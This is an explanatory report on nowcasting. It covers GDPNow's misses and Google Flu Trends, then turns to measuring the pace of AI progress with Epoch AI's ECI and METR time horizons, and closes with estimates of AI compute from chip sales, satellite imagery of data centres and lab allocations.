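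The gold was hard to find in the official data. Higgins (2025) writes in *The Switch* that the preliminary report has only a broad category for industrial supplies. The full trade report a week later has a line for gold, but it barely moved because the Census Bureau had classified the gold bars as "finished metal shapes". The surge appeared only in a separate BEA table released 90 minutes later, which showed gold imports averaging $29.1 billion a month in January and February. Swiss figures on gold exports to the United States often come out a week or more before the preliminary US report, but GDPNow doesn't use them.

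The Atlanta Fed broke its rule against changing the model's code partway through a quarter when it introduced the gold-free version on 6 March. It had broken that rule only once before, in 2020.

The final nowcast was −2.7% with gold and −1.5% without it. The BEA's first figure was −0.3%, so gold explains only half of the 2.4-point miss. Five days before the final nowcast, the version without gold was −0.4%, within 0.1 points of the BEA's figure, but another preliminary trade report then lowered it.

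Much of the remaining error seems to come from medicines. Companies were importing huge quantities of them, and GDPNow subtracted these imports from growth. A matching rise in inventories should have cancelled out the subtraction, but the Census Bureau's inventory data barely included the medicines. The BEA noticed the gap and used its judgement to raise its own inventory figure. Higgins gives the same reason for another large miss that June, in GDPNow's forecast of the BEA's revisions to its inventory figures. GDPNow can follow the BEA's published method closely, but it cannot predict adjustments based on judgement.

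Forecasters who use judgement came closer to the actual figure than the standard model. The average forecast in the April Blue Chip survey of economists was positive but below 1%, so it was at most 1.3 percentage points too high.

Trade in precious metals may have distorted GDPNow again the following winter. On 8 January 2026, new trade data helped double its fourth-quarter estimate from 2.7% to 5.4%. In *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, Cetina points to large exports of precious metals such as gold, silver and platinum, and suggests that the 2025 repair was too narrow. Later trade data erased nearly all of the contribution from net exports, but the final nowcast was still 1.6 percentage points too high.

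### The government shutdown

In October and November 2025, a US government shutdown cut off most of the data that GDP nowcasts use. The Atlanta Fed skipped updates when no new monthly figures had appeared, and its update on 7 October used a single private survey. From the start of October to mid-November, its third-quarter estimate stayed between 3.8% and 4.1%. The estimate was steady mostly because so little new data arrived, so its steadiness was weak evidence of confidence.

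The shutdown also delayed the data needed to check two conflicting nowcasts. Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release* reported that GDPNow put third-quarter growth at 3.9% and the New York Fed's model put it at 2.35%. The BEA (2025) cancelled its first estimate, which would normally have come out in October, and scheduled a replacement for 23 December. The replacement estimate was 4.3%, so both nowcasts had been too low, New York's by about two points.

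The delay also affected the next quarter. GDPNow usually starts on a new quarter about 90 days before the first official figure, but for the fourth quarter of 2025 it started only 59 days before. In mid-February it still estimated that government spending had grown by 1.4%, although much of the federal government had been closed for the first six weeks of the quarter. This may partly explain why the fourth-quarter miss was so large.

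### Revisions to the official figure

The size of all these errors depends on which official estimate the nowcast is compared with. A chart in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 0.2%, down from the BEA's original estimate of 1.4%. Measured against the newer figure, GDPNow's error for that quarter was 2.8 percentage points rather than 1.6.

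Revisions can also make a nowcast look more accurate. In early September 2026, GDPNow estimated third-quarter growth at 4.7%. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 3.4%, 1.3 points below the nowcast. About a month later, the BEA raised its figure to 4.3% (Revell, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*, 2026), which reduced the gap to 0.4 points. The 0.9-point revision was larger than GDPNow's average error.

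GDPNow forecasts the first official GDP figure, so it is fair to judge it against that figure. Later figures matter more for policy, and nowcasts tend to be less accurate against them. When Almuzara and colleagues compare the New York reconstruction with the BEA's third estimate instead of its first, the pre-pandemic mean squared error rises from 1.3 to 2.1.

### Google Flu Trends

GDP nowcasts mostly use statistics that agencies collect to measure the economy, whereas Google Flu Trends used a by-product of people's behaviour, their Google searches. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure one to two weeks late, while Google's estimate lagged by about a day.

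In *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tested 50 million common search queries against the CDC's past flu figures and kept the 45 that together matched best. On data set aside for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, as good as the best of GDPNow's bridge equations.

Google Flu Trends first failed in the spring of 2009, when it underestimated the new H1N1 flu, which arrived outside the usual season. Google revised the model that autumn. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

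Lazer and colleagues showed that a very simple model would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. They built it from the usual seasonal pattern and CDC figures that were already weeks old. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google's system, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. The search data was useful, but it worked best as a supplement to the official figures, and Google was using it as a replacement.

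One of the two main causes Lazer and colleagues proposed was overfitting, which means matching accidental patterns in past data. Google had searched 50 million queries for ones that fit only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance or because they followed the same seasons. The developers had to remove queries about high school basketball, for example, because the basketball season coincides with flu season. A model built this way partly detects winter, which would explain why it missed a flu outbreak in spring.

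The other proposed cause was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if no more people were sick. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Google never published the 45 queries. Lazer and colleagues also warned that people could manipulate a system like this if they knew which behaviour it tracked, but didn't claim that anyone had done so here.

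Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. That year, Yang, Santillana and Kou's *Accurate Estimation of Influenza Epidemics Using Google Search Data via ARGO* introduced a model that changed Google's approach in two ways. ARGO combined searches with the CDC's recent figures, and it re-estimated its weights every week from the latest two years of data, so it would gradually stop using a search term that no longer tracked the flu. It was more accurate than both Google's system and models that used only past CDC figures.

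### Large shocks and changed relationships

A nowcast can stay accurate through a large shock if its inputs keep their usual relationship with GDP. In the second quarter of 2020, the worst on record, GDPNow's final estimate was −32.1%, 0.8 points from the BEA's first figure. It was off by 2.4 points in the first quarter of 2025, when the economy barely shrank. Retail sales and construction collapsed in 2020, but they still measured the same parts of GDP as before. In 2025 the import figures included a great deal of gold, so their usual relationship with GDP no longer held. The flu model failed in a similar way when the relationship between searching and being sick changed.

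Sudden breaks are hard to nowcast even when these relationships hold, because most of the data arrive too late. GDPNow missed by nearly 4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020, when the economy collapsed in the last few weeks, and by about as much in the rebound that summer. Its estimate for the second quarter was very accurate, but it came at the end of July, when the recession was already common knowledge. The average error of final nowcasts is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would warn of a break in time to act.

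In each case, people found the problem by comparing the model with other data and then fixed it by hand. The Atlanta Fed needed about a week to adjust for gold, because a detailed trade report was due. Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high for well over a year before the errors became widely known, even though the CDC published a figure every week. AI labs can change what they release and how they test it, much as Google changed its search engine, and no official figure would reveal the resulting drift in an AI nowcast.

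## Measuring the pace of AI progress from benchmark results

Pace is a change divided by the time it took. Economists measure the change in GDP in dollars, and an extra billion dollars of output, adjusted for prices, is the same amount in any year. AI capability has no natural unit like this. If one model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 60% and a later one raises it from 89% to 99%, both add ten points, but the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second removes about 91% of them. The scores alone don't show which advance was bigger.

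*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI has this problem. Claiming that progress is exponential, or that it has stalled, requires an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks mostly just rank models. A model that outscores another on a decent test is probably better at whatever the test covers, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much better. A small rise in the score could reflect a huge improvement in what the model can do, or almost none.

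This is a problem for a nowcast of AI progress, which has to estimate a rate. The two best-known scales address it differently. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores themselves, while METR's time horizon uses the time people need for each task.

### How the ECI turns scores into a scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. It can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one once the benchmark is saturated, meaning that both score close to 100%. Epoch AI points out that models now move between these extremes so quickly that one benchmark can't reveal a long-run trend.

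*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gives each model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

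On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 would score 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The steps in capability are equal, but the last one barely raises the score. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, the same models would score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%, so the last step would be easy to see. The scores of models that have taken both tests show how much harder the second one is, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken only one of them.

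The method estimates the unobserved capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method estimates 253 numbers from them, so it has about five scores for each.

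The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes one benchmark, a set of common-sense language puzzles called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

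On the paper's scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To check whether this estimate depended on the choice of benchmarks, the researchers refitted their statistical model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

However, that check can't answer Lewis's objection. Suppose someone preferred to measure capability as u = e^C and difficulty as d = e^D. The formula would become

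score = u^α ÷ (u^α + d^α)

and would predict exactly the same scores. On the C scale, capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year. On the u scale, it multiplies by 1.7 every year, which is exponential growth. No benchmark result could ever favour one scale over the other. Even the S-curve is partly a matter of choice, since the researchers found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit the scores just as well.

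A claim that the pace of progress has suddenly doubled depends less on the choice of scale than a claim that progress is exponential. If the pace abruptly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on any smooth rescaling, because the rescaling multiplies the pace just before and just after the break by the same factor. A gradual acceleration can disappear under rescaling, because any smooth upward curve is a straight line on the right scale. In practice, estimates of a sudden change still depend partly on the scale, because they need months of data on each side of the break, and the factor can vary over those months.

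### How the ECI differs from a factor model

The ECI resembles the dynamic factor models that central banks use. Both explain many series with one hidden quantity, and the slope of a benchmark plays a similar role to the loading of an economic series. Both can also work with data that has many missing values.

The main difference is that the ECI has no equation linking one month to the next. It estimates each AI model's capability separately, and analysts then draw a trend line through the record-holders. The ECI can use a model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its score on another, so the actual score can differ from the prediction, which nowcasters call news. But before a new model has any scores, analysts can predict its capability only from the trend line.

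The ECI method also gives every score the same weight, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. A factor model estimates how noisy each series is and relies less on the noisy ones. A GDP nowcast gets its units from GDP, which is one of its series. The ECI has no equivalent series, so it needs anchors to set its units.

A single factor is enough for most GDP nowcasts, and one number also accounts for most of the differences between AI models. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the ECI method's predictions accounted for roughly 81% of the variation in scores on average (R² = 0.81). But some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended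 to do the reverse. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second factor, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The mix of benchmarks in an index affects estimates of pace as well as rankings. If labs shift their effort towards coding, an index with many coding benchmarks will rise faster than overall capability, and an index with few will rise more slowly.

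### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's scale has a unit that anyone can understand, the working time of a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timing people with relevant expertise on software tasks that ranged from very short ones to day-long research problems. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

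chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. This is the ECI formula again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR gets the difficulty from a stopwatch instead of estimating it from the models' own scores.

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t), so a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example would be one hour. The model may finish or fail a four-hour task in minutes, so its horizon doesn't measure how long it can work.

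*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links the two scales. The researchers fitted a line from ECI-style capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the conversion, in minutes, was

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives a time horizon of about three hours. A year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. The combined scale predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. But the combined scale and time horizons both rose steadily over the same years, and any two series that do so will be strongly correlated. An R² of 0.85 is therefore only limited evidence that they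 measure the same thing.

### What happens when the tasks run out

Time horizon estimates become very uncertain once a model can do nearly all the tasks. On a set of eight-hour tasks, with a β of 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass 60% and one with a 24-hour horizon would pass 75%, a difference that is easy to detect. A model with a 66-hour horizon would pass 89%, and one with a 132-hour horizon would pass 94%. With 31 such tasks, that last doubling would add only one or two passes.

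METR's tasks have already become too short to measure the best models precisely. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) had expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty intervals. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the new limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing them. Timing people is slow and expensive. If two people each did fifty new 32-hour tasks, they would need 3,200 hours in total.

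Errors in the measured times humans take to complete tasks affect METR's time horizons much more than the pace at which they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about those times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because doubling every human time doubles every horizon but leaves the number of months between doublings the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR might have given its harder tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's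 data.

Hours aren't an interval scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Difficulty for an AI hardly increased with human time for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily below and above that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the conversion formula above, the best models crossed most of the 2 to 30 minute range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 46 minutes. This may have made progress in that period look faster than it was. It can't explain rapid doublings since then, because the horizons have been well above 30 minutes.

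### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests public models on new and much longer tasks. It reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. The original 2025 estimate was a doubling every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold each year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

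The update also included tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

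Models are improving at such work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings only rank the models, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Benchmarks probably bias most estimates of pace upwards, because they consist largely of tasks that labs find easiest to train for. Labs improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so the bias exists even if nobody deliberately games the benchmarks.

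Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with what OpenAI and Google had reported about tasks inside their companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an AI can be given. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. The ratio is also fragile, because if a fifth of the jobs in an office are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information,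 even an excellent model will have an 80% horizon near zero.

### Has progress accelerated?

The ECI's two headline trends, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, compare two kinds of model more than two periods. The slower trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, by which time reasoning models had been out for five months. Some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data are:

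| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is twice as wide as the one for o3, partly because o3 is close to GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, and partly because fewer benchmarks can still tell the strongest models apart. At 14 points a year, the 6.4-point interval for Claude Fable 5 equals more than five months of progress.

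Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. A trend line that starts at o1-mini and rises 14 points a year gives about 167 for early November, so the new record is about half a year ahead of the trend. The record could mark a further acceleration, but two models released in the same month aren't enough to establish one.

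In April 2026, Epoch AI formally tested four metrics for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a single straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and a third was a line that could break at one date. The other five could bend upwards by different amounts, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

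A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so the team judged the curves on data not used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the earliest four or five models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another model and repeated this. They also tested the curves on versions of the data that fill in every day between releases, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

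Three of the four metrics accelerated, and the pair of lines predicted them best. On these metrics, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line best predicted the fourth metric, WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that labs have not trained for much. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

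There is strong evidence that progress in coding and mathematics has sped up. The size and shape of the speed-up are much less certain, because on each metric several of the upward-bending curves fit the data almost as well as the pair of lines, and these curves imply very different future progress. The mathematics index and the ECI also share several benchmarks, so the three metrics provide only about two and a half independent pieces of evidence.

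The test also used information that a nowcaster would not have had at the time. Epoch AI held back later models, but its ECI scores for earlier models were the latest estimates, which draw on benchmarks that came out afterwards. The idea of separate lines for reasoning models also came from hindsight, much like the New York Fed's COVID factor. A proper test would need the index scores as they were estimated at the time.

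### How soon a doubled pace would be visible

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulates the task a nowcaster would face. In the simulation, capability rises steadily until the start of 2027, then twice as fast. The researchers generated benchmark scores from this trajectory, estimated capabilities from those scores, and fitted a line with one break to the estimates for the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, detection took two to three months.

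Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster if all models accelerated than if only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and an eightfold speed-up was not much easier to detect than a doubling. This suggests that the timing of an alarm depended more on noise in the first few scores than on how much the pace had changed.

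The researchers also ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They describe the method as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the detection time but omits the false-alarm rate, which makes the result sound much better than it is.

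Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled, and the method detects every real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm should raise the analyst's estimate only to 23%. With the lowest rate in the simulation, 14%, it should rise to 44%. Either estimate would justify looking for other evidence, but not much more.

The settings were also fairly favorable. The example in the paper's appendix has 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a steady rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. In reality, labs choose which results to publish, and a sudden acceleration could exhaust the existing benchmarks before anyone had built harder ones. The invented scores are also based on the assumption that one number describes each model's capability.

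The random noise in the example, 0.05 units, equals only about a month of progress, but actual ECI scores are less precise. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model after three months would be 3.5 points above the old trend, about the same as the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score. Two to three months would also usually contain only one or two record-setting models, since 13 reasoning models set a new ECI record from September 2024 to June 2026, or roughly one every seven weeks.

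When the researchers applied the method to real data, it found a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 was just under their threshold of 2, so the method failed to flag the clearest acceleration on record. METR's time horizons suggest a similar change that year, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. The researchers had more than a year of later data when they ran this check, so it can't confirm that two or three months of data would have been enough to detect the change.

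Finally, the simulation measures detection time from when faster models appear in public results. Outsiders don't see what labs are using before then, apart from rare inspections such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If a lab kept its faster models to itself for three months, detection would take five to six months instead of two to three.

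## What purchases of computing power and hiring reveal

Compute purchases and hiring might reveal a change of pace before any benchmark does. Compute purchases are fairly easy to track, because chipmakers publish accounts every quarter and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Hiring data are easy to collect, since labs advertise most jobs openly, but it is much less clear what they measure.

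### From an order to a model

A chip goes through several stages before it contributes to a released model, and most of them leave some public record:

| Stage | Public record | When it appears | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Contracts, company filings | Often a year or more before the chips are running | Plans change, and totals cover many years |
| Chip sale | Chipmakers' accounts, customs records | Weeks after the quarter ends | Prices and product mix are estimates |
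| Data centre | Satellite images, permits | During construction | The user is often secret |
| Power | Permits, visible cooling equipment | Around start-up | Capacity differs from actual use |
| Training run | Almost none | After release, if ever | The lab's split between uses is secret |
| Release | The lab's announcement | The same day | The model may be months old |

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its initial public offering (IPO) gave outsiders an unusually full view of its compute orders. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that the company typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Press accounts of the filing gave very different totals. One put planned compute spending at up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and another put the chip contracts at $800 billion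 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), presumably because they counted different commitments. Neither total shows how much compute will arrive in a given quarter, and the filing omits how much of the contracted capacity Anthropic has received or is using.

A lab in a hurry can also avoid the long wait by buying short-term compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly report that compute costs then rose by 77% in the third quarter, which implies a quarterly bill of roughly $10 billion. About $5 billion of it was for short-term compute, at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. A list of long-term orders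 would therefore have missed around half of the quarter's spending, and because of the higher prices, spending grew faster than the amount of compute purchased.

### Counting chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate the number. Analysts split Nvidia's AI computing revenue among its chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, and then divide each model's revenue by its estimated price.

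This method can be tested against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell figure was 15% too low. Because a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many calculations per second as a Hopper, the model's error in total compute was about 7%. That is very good for an estimate from accounts, but Nvidia is the easiest case. For Google's own chips (TPUs), Epoch AI has to work from remarks by Google's partner Broadcom and a model of production costs. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* page lists the estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain.

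Epoch AI adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used Hopper chip. The conversion matters because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total compute shipped doubled. It also reports that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

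Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Trade data can locate chips only by country, so they can't show how chips are divided among the leading labs in the United States, where most of them are based.

Cloud companies' financial accounts are another source, since firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle buy many of the chips that labs rent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, about two thirds of it for servers and networks. At that rate, $10 billion of extra capital spending would pay for roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. But cloud companies serve many other customers and also build for themselves, so an outsider can't tell which lab, if any, will use the extra capacity.

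Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start working between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells them. The length of this delay affects the estimated amount of compute as well as its timing, because with a longer delay, more of the chips running today belong to an older generation.

### Watching data centres

Data centres take much longer to build than chips take to install. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. During that time anyone can get satellite images of the site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs, and sharper commercial images show the cooling equipment.

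The cooling equipment is the most useful part, because nearly all the electricity a chip consumes becomes heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, estimates its capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, and calculates

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building listed a water flow that implies almost exactly the same capacity. The estimates are usually less accurate than this, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

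Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers. Some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious external cooling equipment.

Permits can reveal plans for a data centre before anything is visible from above. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and American operators normally need an air-quality permit for them. The permit documents often list the number and size of the generators, and may include blueprints. However, the plans may change, and some local authorities don't put the documents online.

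Converting power into compute requires knowing which chips a building holds. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 Hopper chips or 48,000 Blackwells. Each Blackwell does more computation, so the same building would hold about 69,000 H100-equivalents if filled with Hoppers and 121,000 if filled with Blackwells. Analysts usually infer the chips from when the building opened and what its owner was buying at the time.

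As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Such a wide interval is a problem for a nowcast, because if the database grew by a tenth in a quarter, the cause could be new construction or Epoch AI finding more old buildings. The record for a single site partly avoids this problem, since the largest projects are the hardest to miss. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the single-site record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 and the record for compute every seven months, presumably because newer chips do more computation per watt.

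Few outsiders could check these estimates in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a competing model to companies.

### Which lab uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips with advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of five labs had at the end of 2025:

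| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate has the best support, because the company disclosed that its compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked the estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services. The two methods agreed closely for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but less closely for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

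Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper chips or growth late in the year, among other things, could explain the gap, and it allows for a larger error. Satellite evidence offers some support for the figure, since an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself. Still, OpenAI is a poor source for such an important number because it competes with Anthropic and has an interest in impressing its investors.

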